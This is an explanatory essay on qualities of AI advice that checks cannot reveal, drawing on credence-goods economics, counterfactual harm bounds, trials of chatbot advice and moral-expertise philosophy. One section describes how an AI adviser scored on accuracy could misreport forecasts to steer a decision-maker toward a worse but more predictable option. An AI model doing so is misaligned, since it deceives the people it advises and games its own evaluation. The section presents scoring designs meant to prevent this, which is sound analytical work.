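# Qualities of AI output that no test, audit or later observation can reveal

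## What does it mean for a quality to stay hidden after every check?

A credence quality is a property of a good or service that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from the economics of consumer information, where the standard examples are car repairs, surgery and organic food. Much of what people now ask of AI systems has credence qualities. A user may act on an answer, live with the result, and still not know whether the answer was good. A better check would reveal some of these qualities, but others may stay hidden however much anyone spends on checking.

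### Search, experience and credence

The economist Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction, between search qualities and experience qualities, in 1970. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates it with examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, which the buyer learns by eating it.

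Nelson wanted to know what keeps advertisers honest, and the answer depends on whether the buyer can check a quality before she pays. If the dress in the shop does not match the advertisement, she can see the difference and leave without buying it. She cannot taste the tuna until she has bought it, so her main control over the advertiser is whether she buys the brand again.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after the purchase. When a mechanic replaces a part in a stalling car and the car then runs, the owner knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. Chiu and Karni (2020) draw this distinction in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that brake shoes replaced too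 early work exactly as well as brake shoes replaced in time, so a good result does not show that the service was needed. He adds that a wisdom tooth in perfect condition at the last check-up may still start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist did anything wrong. Reputation is a weak remedy here because customers who never find out that they were cheated cannot warn others.

One purchase usually has qualities of all three kinds. In a car repair, the garage's hourly rate is a search quality, whether the car starts is an experience quality, and whether it needed the new part is a credence quality. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint on competition between AI providers, sorts the qualities of AI services in the same way. It builds a theoretical model on the premise that users can usually observe price, interface and speed, but often cannot fully observe reliability or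 the downstream cost of errors, even after use. It does not measure how often this premise holds.

### Conversion

Conversion means using a test, an audit or later observation to turn a credence quality into a search or experience quality. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, opens with a simple example, the advice to ask the mechanic for the old part. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something. If the customer knows what a worn part looks like, it may also show her that the replacement was necessary. Otherwise she has converted only the quality of whether the work was done, and still can't tell whether the car needed it.

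Even the first conversion can fail, since the mechanic may have taken the worn part from another car, as Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. They distinguish checks on inputs, such as the part, from checks on outcomes, such as whether the car still runs next month. Outcome checks can also mislead, because a car can break down a few weeks after a sound repair for unrelated reasons or because the owner neglected it. Economists have run experiments on markets for expert services to study how such partial checks affect sellers' honesty. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) is a recent example that uses language models as both buyers and sellers.

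No shopper can tell by looking at a carrot, or by eating it, whether the farmer grew it organically. Caswell (1998), in *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food*, argues that truthful labelling "transforms credence attributes into search attributes", because the shopper can read the label and choose before she pays. This depends on the label being truthful. The shopper still cannot check the carrot herself, so she relies on the word of a certifier who inspected the farm.

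*Lending Credence* (Holland, 2015) gives a simple model of how a certificate should change a buyer's beliefs about a product. Let Q be the product's true quality, S the standard for certification and f(Q) the buyer's beliefs about quality before she sees any label. The product gets the certificate with probability θ(Q, S), which is 1 if Q is at or above S and otherwise rises as Q approaches S. By Bayes' theorem, a buyer who sees the certificate should hold beliefs proportional to f(Q) × θ(Q, S). Suppose, for illustration, that half of all farms claiming to be organic meet the standard and that one in five of the others gets certified anyway. Then the certificate should raise the buyer's confidence that the food is organic from 50% to about 83%, but a sixth of the certified food is still mislabelled and she cannot tell which food that is.

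### Hidden for now and hidden in principle

The word "credence" covers two different situations. Kerschbamer and Sutter note that one strand of the literature defines a credence good by the buyer's inability to identify the quality she needs, while the other defines it as a good whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Darby and Karni, in the passage that Holland quotes, wrote that assessing the value "requires additional costly information", which is information that someone could buy.

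Most of the textbook cases are therefore hidden only for now. A second mechanic could have measured the old brake shoes, and a laboratory could analyse the infusion that the patient has to take on trust. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report an estimate, from a survey by the US Department of Transportation, that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Whoever made that estimate could detect unnecessary repairs that the car owners could not.

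A quality can stay hidden for now for three reasons. Checking it may take more money or effort than the answer is worth to the judge (the person or system that has to decide whether an output is good). The check may be slow, as with any forecast before its date. Or the judge may lack the skill to do it. Skill seems to matter a good deal in medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may differ from other people in their health or in their appetite for surgery, so the gap doesn't measure needless operations exactly. Still, we would expect such a gap if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to patients who can recognise them. Lack of skill is also part of the problem with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria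 and on which people make systematic errors of judgment.

A quality is hidden in principle if a judge with no limits on budget, time or expertise still could not find out whether a particular output has it. This is a much stronger condition than the economists' definition, and a quality does not meet it just because nobody has yet found a check.

### Five obstacles in one piece of advice

Suppose a coastal town asks an AI system what to do about flooding. The system advises the council to relocate a low-lying district instead of raising the sea wall in front of it, and the council does so. Thirty years later the old district is a salt marsh, the families live on higher ground, and nobody has drowned.

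Ordinary checks could assess much of that answer. On the first day, anyone could see whether the cost table added up and whether the flood records it cited existed. Ten years later, the council knew whether the move had cost what the system forecast. Five other qualities are harder to check, each for a different reason.

The first thing the council cannot check is what the advice changed, because that depends on how the town would have fared without it. The council might have raised the wall and lost forty houses in the first big storm. Or it might have moved the district anyway because the insurers were already leaving, in which case the advice changed nothing. No archive holds this counterfactual (what would have happened had something been done differently), since there was no event to record.

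The recommendation also contains a value judgment. Relocation broke up a neighbourhood that had stood for two centuries, but it saved later taxpayers the cost of maintaining a wall. Two engineers who agree on every flood forecast can still disagree about whether that trade-off was fair. They may not share a standard for judging the measurements, and without one, more measurement will not settle the disagreement.

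The third quality is the absence of a rare disaster. Suppose the new district sits below a slope that holds in every ordinary storm. If the chance of a deadly landslide is 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of thirty years without one is about 97%. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, that probability is about 99.97%. The first risk is a hundred times the second, yet the town's thirty-year record is almost equally likely under both. The council would need to watch the slope for thousands of years, or watch thousands of similar slopes, to tell the two risks apart, and no sample that large is available.

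Whether relocation was a wise long-range strategy is a separate question from what it changed. Suppose the council could see how the same thirty years of weather would have gone for the town with a higher wall instead. It would then know which choice turned out better over those years, but not which was the better bet in advance, because a run of mild winters would make the wall look better than it was, and a run of violent ones would do the same for the move. A poor strategy could have come out ahead by luck. The usual way to separate skill from luck is to repeat the trial, which the town cannot do with its own history.

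The last question is whether the system left out anything important. Its answer may have omitted the salt water creeping into the wells on the new site, or a national fund that would have paid for half of the wall. Once somebody thinks of such an item, they can usually confirm easily that it is missing. But to confirm that nothing important is missing, a checker would have to go through everything that could bear on the decision, and that list has no end.

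These obstacles could make a quality hidden in principle, but whether they do is an open question in each case. A geologist with a drill may learn more about the slope in a week than the residents learn from watching it for thirty years.

### The output and the source

Besides checking the output itself, we can check its source, the system that produced it. Recalculating the town's cost table is a check on the output and gives evidence about whether this particular answer has the quality. A check on the source gives evidence about how often the system's answers have it. If nine in ten of the system's earlier cost forecasts for public works came within a tenth of the final bill, the council has a reason to rely on the new forecast before anyone has examined it, though this forecast could still be among the one in ten that miss by more.

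The second kind of check may reveal a quality that the first kind can't. For example, no doctor can tell whether a vaccine spared a particular child from measles, since the child might never have caught it, but comparing large vaccinated and unvaccinated groups shows how often the vaccine protects. If the same is true of some of the five qualities of the town's answer, they are hidden in any single case, but comparing many cases can still provide evidence about them.

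Organic certification is only a partial precedent. The certifier can inspect the farm without testing the carrots because "organically grown" is a fact about the farm. An inspector who watched the whole process would know whether every carrot in the field was organic. The soundness of a piece of advice is not a fact about how the system arrived at it, since a careful system can still give bad advice. A record of the system's performance can therefore show how often its advice is sound, but not whether a particular piece of advice is.

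Evidence about how often a system is right can still be very useful. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants worked through tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. In some conditions they could see each system's accuracy score, which is a check on the source. They then often avoided the poor systems, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems in the pool. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated. Participants also did not fully trust the good systems, even with better information. When they saw every quality indicator in a pool of mostly poor systems, they delegated only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

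A hotel review is either deceptive or not, so that experiment had the ground truth (the correct answer against which to score an output) and could measure each system's accuracy. The coastal town lacks that advantage. To score a value judgment, someone would first have to decide what counts as correct. For rare disasters, scoring is easy but requires a long record. Checking the source does not remove the five obstacles, and it gets around some much better than others.

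### "Hard to check" and "hard to check now"

The strongest reason to doubt that a quality can stay hidden after every check is that people call qualities uncheckable when they have merely looked too early. A strategy paper that nobody can evaluate on the day it arrives is much easier to evaluate six months later, when some of its predictions have come true and others have not. Similarly, code that is hard to judge at first later works or breaks in production. Often somebody only needs to go back and ask, and a developer could have its AI system propose a date to review what worked. Some qualities that were once hard to check have also become checkable. A stranger in a taxi once had little way of knowing whether the driver had taken the long way round, but researchers in Athens settled that question with GPS loggers.

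The doubter can object that evidence could bear even on the town's five questions. Neighbouring towns that raised their walls offer a rough comparison, engineers can test the higher wall in ten thousand simulated winters, and a second AI system can search the answer for omissions. These methods are all feasible, so anyone who claims that no evidence could bear on the questions has to explain why these methods fall short.

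But this doubt holds only if more time, money or skill would supply the missing evidence, and for some questions it is not obvious that they would. Experts can disagree for years about whether a research programme is any good, with no date by which the question must be settled. After thirty years, the council knew what the move had cost but was no closer to seeing how those years would have gone without the advice. The doubt has to be considered separately for each of the five qualities, beginning with what the advice changed, because a quality that more effort could reveal is not hidden in principle.

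## Can anyone observe what a piece of advice changed?

Statisticians describe what a piece of advice changed in terms of potential outcomes, the results that one person would get under each option. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to look for work in another city. Let Y(1) be 1 if she would have a job a year after getting the advice and 0 if she would not, and let Y(0) be the same measure if she had not received it. The effect of the advice on her is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if she has a job because of the advice, −1 if she lacks one because of it, and 0 if the advice made no difference to whether she has one.

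She got the advice, so she lives through Y(1) and nobody ever sees Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens for any one person, and in 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A second attempt without the advice would not reveal Y(0), because it would take place in a different year and she would already have heard the advice.

### What a randomised trial recovers

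The problem is much less severe for groups. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the advice, the people with it and the people without it differ only by chance, so each group shows how the other would have fared on average. If 60% of the advised people find work and 50% of the others do, the advice raised the share in work by ten percentage points. A large enough trial can estimate that figure as precisely as needed.

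The trial cannot show how many people the advice helped and how many it harmed. The ten points could mean that the advice got one person in ten into work and nobody is out of work because of it, or they could be what remains after much larger gains and losses cancel out. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of users click when shown the old page and half click when shown the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked on the old page and put off every user who would have.

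Everyone in the job trial belongs to one of four groups: those who would find work either way, only with the advice, only without it, or not at all. The 60% who find work with the advice are the first group plus the second, and the 50% who find work without it are the first plus the third. The trial gives us only these two totals, which limit the size of each group but don't determine it.

The shares helped and harmed therefore depend on the size of the "either way" group. It cannot exceed 50%, because only 50% find work without the advice. It must be at least 10%, because the 60% who find work with the advice and the 50% who find work without it add up to 110%. The share harmed is 50% minus this group, or anywhere from 0 to 40%, and the share helped is 60% minus this group, or anywhere from 10% to 50%.

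| Share of people who would | Least possible harm | An intermediate case | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| find work either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| find work only with the advice (helped) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| find work only without it (harmed) | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| stay out of work either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

All three columns produce exactly the same trial results. In general, if a share p₁ does well with the advice and a share p₀ does well without it, then

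max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Anyone the advice harms would do well without it and badly with it. The upper limit on harm is therefore the number of people who would do well without the advice or the number who would do badly with it, whichever is smaller. Kallus proves that the limits on harm are sharp, meaning that the values between them, and only those, are consistent with the data. A larger trial estimates the limits more precisely but does not bring them closer together.

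### What narrows the range

Knowing more about the participants narrows the bounds. Suppose half of the people in the job trial are recent graduates and half are older workers. Among the graduates, 90% find work with the advice and 50% without it. Among the older workers, 30% find work with it and 50% without it. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%. Applying the formula to each group separately shows that the advice harmed between 0 and 10% of the graduates and between 20% and 50% of the older workers. The range for the overall share harmed therefore narrows from between 0 and 40% to between 10% and 30%. We can now tell that the advice harmed some people, which we couldn't tell from the overall figures alone.

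Finer splits usually narrow the range but rarely reduce it to a single value. Kallus shows that the data determine the exact share of people harmed only if, for practically every kind of person, the outcome under at least one of the options is certain. For example, if a tax office pays a rebate only to people who file a form, a person who got the rebate would certainly not have got it without filing. We therefore know what filing the form changed for her, but not what the advice to file changed, because she might have heard about the rebate from a neighbour and filed anyway.

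An assumption can also reduce the range to a single figure. Anyone who assumes that the job advice harmed nobody can conclude that it helped exactly 10%. But the trial would have produced the same results if the assumption were false. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, describe the assumptions needed to get a single figure as "strong, untestable".

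Most advice from AI systems reaches people outside any trial, and they decide for themselves whether to take it. This widens the range, because those who take the advice may differ from those who don't in unmeasured ways. Gabriel and colleagues work out the limits for this case. The largest possible share harmed is the share of people who took the advice and did badly plus the share who declined it and did well. The smallest possible shares harmed and helped are always zero, so usage records, however extensive, can never prove by themselves that the advice affected anyone. If half of the users took the job advice and their results matched those of the trial, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 45% and the share helped anything from 0 to 55%.

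This bears on the methods a doubter might suggest for the coastal town. Comparing it with neighbouring towns that raised their sea walls is a study without random assignment, since those towns chose their walls for their own reasons. Simulating ten thousand winters is more promising. If the higher wall fails in nearly all of them, and the simulation has predicted the behaviour of existing walls well, the council can be fairly confident about what relocation saved. If the wall fails in half of them, the simulation gives the odds but can't show whether the wall would have failed in the town's own thirty years. Neither method shows whether the council would have relocated the district without being advised to.

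### Two trials of AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a broadly representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants chose a topic from health, careers and relationships, then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes in one of nine randomly assigned versions of the conversation. In eight versions, the model discussed a personal problem. These versions varied in how much the model's instructions stressed safety, how concrete its advice was and whether it had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, it discussed the participant's hobbies or interests.

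About 95% of the participants returned two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot had offered suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the figure within the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%. The conversations therefore seem to have influenced what people did, or at least what they reported doing.

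The researchers found no lasting effect on well-being, which they measured by combining a set of questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on the study's scale (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

People in the advice groups who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the advice may not have caused the difference. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who did not, and the gap was if anything larger. Luettgau and colleagues could randomise the conversations but not who acted on them. They suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

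They also looked for harm to individuals. In every group, roughly 6–8% of participants got markedly worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, and the rates barely differed between groups. This is reassuring about the average, but the formula above shows that it leaves open how many people the advice harmed. If the rate was 7% in both the advice and hobby-chat groups, the advice may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have caused all of the deterioration in its own group while preventing it in a different 7% who would have got worse with the hobby chat.

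The study has other limits. It relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Each had only one conversation, and a filter blocked potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show how either conversation compares with none.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in Kenya in which randomly selected business owners got access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits, but the results differed when the owners were split by how well they had been doing at the start. Those who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups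 seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but they differed in which pieces of advice they chose to put into practice.

If the estimate for the weaker businesses is right, the assistant caused at least some of their owners to lose money, because a group's average can't fall unless someone in it loses. No one can say which owners those were, and other low performers may have gained. The estimates come from subsamples, so they are less certain than the overall result. The finding makes it harder to judge an adviser from its answers alone, because similar advice apparently accompanied gains for some people and losses for others.

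### Whether harm to individuals should count

The Kenyan assistant did no detectable damage on average, but it probably left some people poorer than they would have been without it, so it is unclear whether it was harmless. Statisticians disagree about whether such losses should influence a decision at all.

Kallus argues that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'" if it makes many people worse off, since fairness concerns individuals as well as the average. On this counterfactual view, a treatment harms a person if she does worse with it than she would have done without it. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, instead defend what they call the interventionist view, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers the average outcome in the population. A trial can measure that average directly, so nobody has to guess how each patient would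 have fared otherwise.

Their main argument uses an invented example about tuberculosis, which ranks six outcomes from worst (1) to best (6). Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year (rank 1) and the rest keep a latent infection (rank 4). Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients with some side effects (rank 5) and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection (rank 2). Weak antibiotics fully cure one in six without side effects (rank 6) and leave the rest with a less resistant infection (rank 3). The average rank is 3.5 in all three cases.

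Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of the patients compared with no treatment, so the doctors switch to them. Weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones, so they switch again. But weak antibiotics leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of the patients worse off than no treatment would, so the doctors end up with a treatment that their own rule would reject if they compared it with no treatment.

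The example is a good reason not to decide by counting winners and losers, because the count ignores how much each person wins or loses. It is a weaker argument against caring about individual harm. The circle cannot arise when there are only two outcomes, such as having a job or not, because the share of people helped minus the share harmed then equals the average effect. Counting winners and losers therefore gives the same ranking as comparing averages.

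The disagreement matters even with two outcomes if harming a person is worse than failing to help one. Suppose the job adviser's owner thinks that making someone miss out on a job is twice as bad as getting someone a job is good. In the trial with 60% and 50%, the share helped must be ten points larger than the share harmed, so by the owner's standard the advice is worth giving only if it harms fewer than 10% of people. The trial results are consistent with any share from 0 to 40%, so the owner cannot decide from them, though someone who cared only about the total number of people in work could.

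### How advice can distort its own score

A trial also needs many similar cases, and a decision-maker facing a single choice often has only an adviser's forecasts of what each option would lead to. Comparing those forecasts with what happened tests only the forecast for the option the decision-maker took, because the other options produce no result. Since the advice influences that choice, the adviser can affect which of its own forecasts anyone tests.

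For ordinary forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather, a proper scoring rule encourages honesty because a forecaster expects the best score when she reports what she believes. One example is the quadratic score, in which the loss is (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is smallest when the forecast is also p, and it then equals p(1 − p).

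Suppose the coastal town can enter only one of two bids for a national grant. Bid A would succeed 20% of the time and bid B 40% of the time. The council asks an AI system for both probabilities, enters the bid with the higher one and scores the system by the quadratic loss on that bid's result. If the system reports both honestly, the council enters bid B and the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it reports 20% for bid A but only 10% for bid B, the council enters bid A and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The false report lowers the expected loss by a third and halves the town's chance of a grant. Nobody ever tests the false report, because the council never enters bid B.

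The distortion arises because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so the forecaster's expected penalty is smaller for a near-certain failure than for a promising gamble. Other accuracy scores have the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example with a logarithmic score in which the adviser does better by steering the decision-maker from an option with a 50% chance of success to one with a 25% chance.

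Choosing an adviser by its accuracy record would make matters worse here, because the council would pick the system that keeps steering it towards the worse bid. Across a hundred such bids, the dishonest system's 20% forecasts come true about twenty times, so it looks perfectly calibrated, and its average loss is lower than an honest system's.

No one has to design a system to behave like this. Hudson notes that a model could come to do so if it searches for the reports with the best expected score, or if competition between AI providers favours the systems with the best records. A model trained only on past events could also keep maximising its score when its forecasts affect the result.

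### Keeping the adviser honest

Othman and Sandholm were the first to treat the problem formally, in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker picks an option by a fixed rule without randomness, no score can give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Forecasts for rejected options cannot be checked against an outcome, so nothing penalises a false one. Othman and Sandholm also found a score that secures honesty about only the option the decision-maker takes.

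*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) restates that score, which for the grant works as a bonus. The council pays the system one point if the bid succeeds and subtracts the quadratic loss either way. Honest reports lead to bid B and an expected payment of 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The false report leads to bid A and an expected payment of 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, so the system no longer gains by lying. It can still report any figure below 40% for bid A without affecting its payment. The bonus also requires the council to state in advance how good each result would be. That is easy for a grant, but a town may not agree on it for something like relocating a neighbourhood.

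Chen and Kash went on to describe every proper score for any decision rule, including rules that involve chance. In their general formula, the part of the score that depends on the result is divided by the probability that the decision-maker takes the option. For example, the council could enter the bid with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other bid 10% of the time, then divide the quadratic loss by 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which bid it entered. The larger weight on the less likely bid offsets how rarely the council enters it, so the average score includes the full loss on both forecasts, whichever bid the council prefers. Honest reports now give an average loss of 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40. Reporting 10% for bid B raises the loss on that forecast to 0.33, for a total of 0.49.

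Trials also rely on random choice, but choosing at random means sometimes taking the worse option. Here that lowers the town's chance of a grant from 40% to 38%, which many councils might accept. But nobody would accept a 10% chance of leaving families behind a failing sea wall. The council could lower that chance to 1 in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply the loss by a thousand whenever the worse option came up. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that training an AI system with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

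Hudson's alternative uses two or more advisers and needs no random choice. Each adviser's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, all measured on the option that the council takes. An adviser therefore gains nothing by steering the council towards a predictable option, because the others' accuracy improves just as much. The council also agrees to believe the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. If one adviser reports 10% for bid B and the other reports the true 40%, the council enters bid B. The false forecast has an expected loss of 0.33 and the honest one 0.24, so the honest adviser is 0.09 ahead. If both report 10%, either can gain the same 0.09 by switching to the truth.

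Hudson proves that under these rules the council takes its best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no adviser could do better by changing its report alone. In a small simulated environment, training on this kind of score also improved the models' forecasts and could remove manipulative behaviour they had learned earlier. The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities, which real systems are unlikely to do. Training on similar data may lead two AI systems to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. If both sincerely but wrongly believe that bid B has a 10% chance, the council enters bid A, both systems score zero, and no one discovers the mistake.

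So far the adviser has cared only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers advisers who also care what the decision-maker does. In his example, a mayor is choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier adjusts the forecaster's pay to cancel what she would gain from the booking, which leaves her with an ordinary proper score. This works fully only if the mayor knows how much she stands to gain. If he knows it roughly, Boutilier can still set a limit on how far she will shade her forecast. Unlike the council, the mayor can check the forecast whichever option he chooses, because the venue doesn't affect the weather.

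Paying for advice becomes harder still when someone has to interpret the result. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies language models that give paid advice whose success a judge then assesses, where the judge may itself be a language model. The adviser's report should influence the decision, but "it must not write its own answer key". Della Penna derives a condition under which honesty still pays:

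γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more the adviser earns by being honest than by lying when its report has no effect on the judge, and D is the most it could gain from swaying the decision. L measures how strongly its pay depends on the verdict, and ε how far its report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. With γ = 0.2, D = 0.05 and L = 1, honesty is guaranteed if the report can shift those probabilities by 5 percentage points, but not if it can shift them by 10. Higher pay can outweigh an interest in the decision, because γ grows while D stays the same, but it cannot offset influence over the judge, because L grows along with γ. That influence hardly matters for a grant bid, because the ministry's letter will be a yes or a no whatever the adviser wrote. It matters more when a judge has to decide whether moving the district was a good outcome, because the judge may already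 have read the report that recommended the move.

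## Is there anything to check a value judgment against?

A recommendation combines factual premises with a judgment about how much different goods matter. In the coastal town example, suppose the AI system forecasts that over fifty years the higher wall would cost $60 million and relocation $40 million, that both would protect people equally well, and that relocation would uproot 200 households. Engineers and accountants can check all of this. Relocation would save $20 million, or $100,000 per household, so the advice to relocate depends on the judgment, which no engineer can check, that letting a household stay in its old neighbourhood is worth less than $100,000.

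Working out the threshold is still useful because it shows how much depends on the value judgment. If relocation saved only $200,000, the threshold would be $1,000 per household, and almost everyone would choose to keep the neighbourhood. If it saved $2 billion, the threshold would be $10 million, and almost everyone would choose relocation. The value judgment decides the matter only somewhere between those extremes. The calculation also rests on a less visible value judgment, that savings for later taxpayers can make up for losses to the families who live there now.

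Unlike the town's trade-off, many disputes that look moral turn out to be mostly about facts. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, which discusses the ethicists who advise hospitals, gives the examples of whether a patient is capable of making her own decisions, whether an old directive still reflects her wishes and whether she is in pain.

### Finding a moral expert

The philosopher Sarah McGrath uses the term "pure moral deference" for adopting someone else's moral view because you think their moral judgment is better than yours, not because they know more facts. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, she contrasts this with a student who accepts a history professor's opinion about which Nazi was the worst, relying on the professor's knowledge of what each man did. If a council has checked every figure and still adopts the system's weighting because the system recommends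 it, that is pure moral deference.

McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with deferring to someone else on moral questions, but she worries about how to find the right person. Someone who knows no meteorology can tally how often a weather app's forecasts come true, and anyone can tell a good cobbler by wearing the shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give different answers to moral questions, and to decide which of them is more reliable we have to use our own moral judgment, which isn't an independent check.

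Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with the user can mislead her. Suppose that yes-or-no moral questions have right answers and that she gets 60% of them right. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, will agree with her 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). An adviser who shares all of her opinions will always agree with her but will be right only 60% of the time. If she picks the one who agrees with her more often, she will pick the worse one. Agreement is still some evidence, since an adviser who tossed a coin would agree with her only half of the time. But it misleads her when an adviser shares her mistakes, and she doesn't know which of her opinions are mistakes.

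Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, discusses this difficulty, which Scott LaBarge named the credentials problem. The problem is what grounds a non-expert could have for accepting the testimony of a supposed moral expert. Only people who have little need of the testimony could verify it. An adviser could therefore know a great deal about right and wrong without anyone else having good reason to trust it.

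Lists of qualifications don't reliably identify people whose moral judgments are correct. Singer has proposed that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed about the facts and have time to reflect. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet the criteria better than anyone and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong. A language model that has absorbed the philosophical literature could also meet most of the criteria, but that wouldn't show that its moral judgments were correct.

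McGrath thinks we do have some evidence about moral questions, and that ethics differs from weather forecasting in degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence of injustice. She also describes a kind of track record. If you and I have often disagreed about moral questions and I have usually come to agree with you after further reflection, I have some reason to think you are right about the questions we still disagree about.

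Pierson and Gibert suggest applying this on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the position of women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepts that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, though we would have to compare it with the records of rival schools. Like a forecaster's record, this checks the source of a judgment, but we score it by the moral views we hold today. If some of those views are wrong, we mark the reformers down for any correct views of theirs that we have not yet accepted.

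### What would make the judgment sound

Philosophers disagree about what makes a value judgment sound, and each view would allow a different check.

Moral realists hold that a value judgment is sound if it is true, whatever anyone thinks of it. Checking the system's weighting would then mean comparing it with the moral truth, but there is no agreed way to find out what that is. Cholbi explains why scientific testing is not a good model. Physicists who disagree about theory can often agree about what they observe, and they reject a theory whose predictions fail. The nearest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a particular case. Utilitarianism implies, for example, that a doctor may sometimes hasten the death of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. People count this for or against the theory depending on whether they already find it plausible or abhorrent. Someone who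 consults a moral expert often wants to know which of these reactions is right.

If there are moral truths, we would expect some people to know them better than others, yet deferring to those people seems strange. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this as a problem for realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems strange because it is like deferring to an equal, which would be strange in any subject. If so, the council needs some reason to think the system's moral judgment is better than its own before it defers, and realists have no agreed test for that.

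Relativists think the soundness of a value judgment depends on the values of a person or a culture. This makes checking easier, because the council could compare the system's weighting with the town's earlier decisions and a survey of residents. But the families in the low-lying district and the taxpayers on the hill may have different values, and a relativist has no further standard for choosing between them.

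On another family of views, a judgment is sound if people would endorse it after ideal deliberation, with all the relevant information, unlimited time and no bias. Nobody deliberates under those conditions, so nobody can observe what people would endorse under them. The town could give fifty residents two weeks with the evidence and then ask them to vote, but that would show only what they thought after two weeks. However long they had, a vote couldn't show whether more thought would change their minds.

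Constructivist philosophers hold that the right answer is whatever a correct procedure of reasoning produces. We can follow part of such a procedure ourselves. Gibert gives the example of the Kantian test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. "I will break promises when it suits me" fails, because nobody would rely on promises if everyone acted that way. But the test seems less useful for the town, because everyone could act on the principle of moving a neighbourhood when the savings are large enough, or on the principle of protecting old neighbourhoods when the town can afford it.

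Preference views seem to make value judgments easier to check. If advice is sound when it gives people what they want, the council can ask the relocated families thirty years later whether they are glad they moved, and soundness would then be an experience quality.

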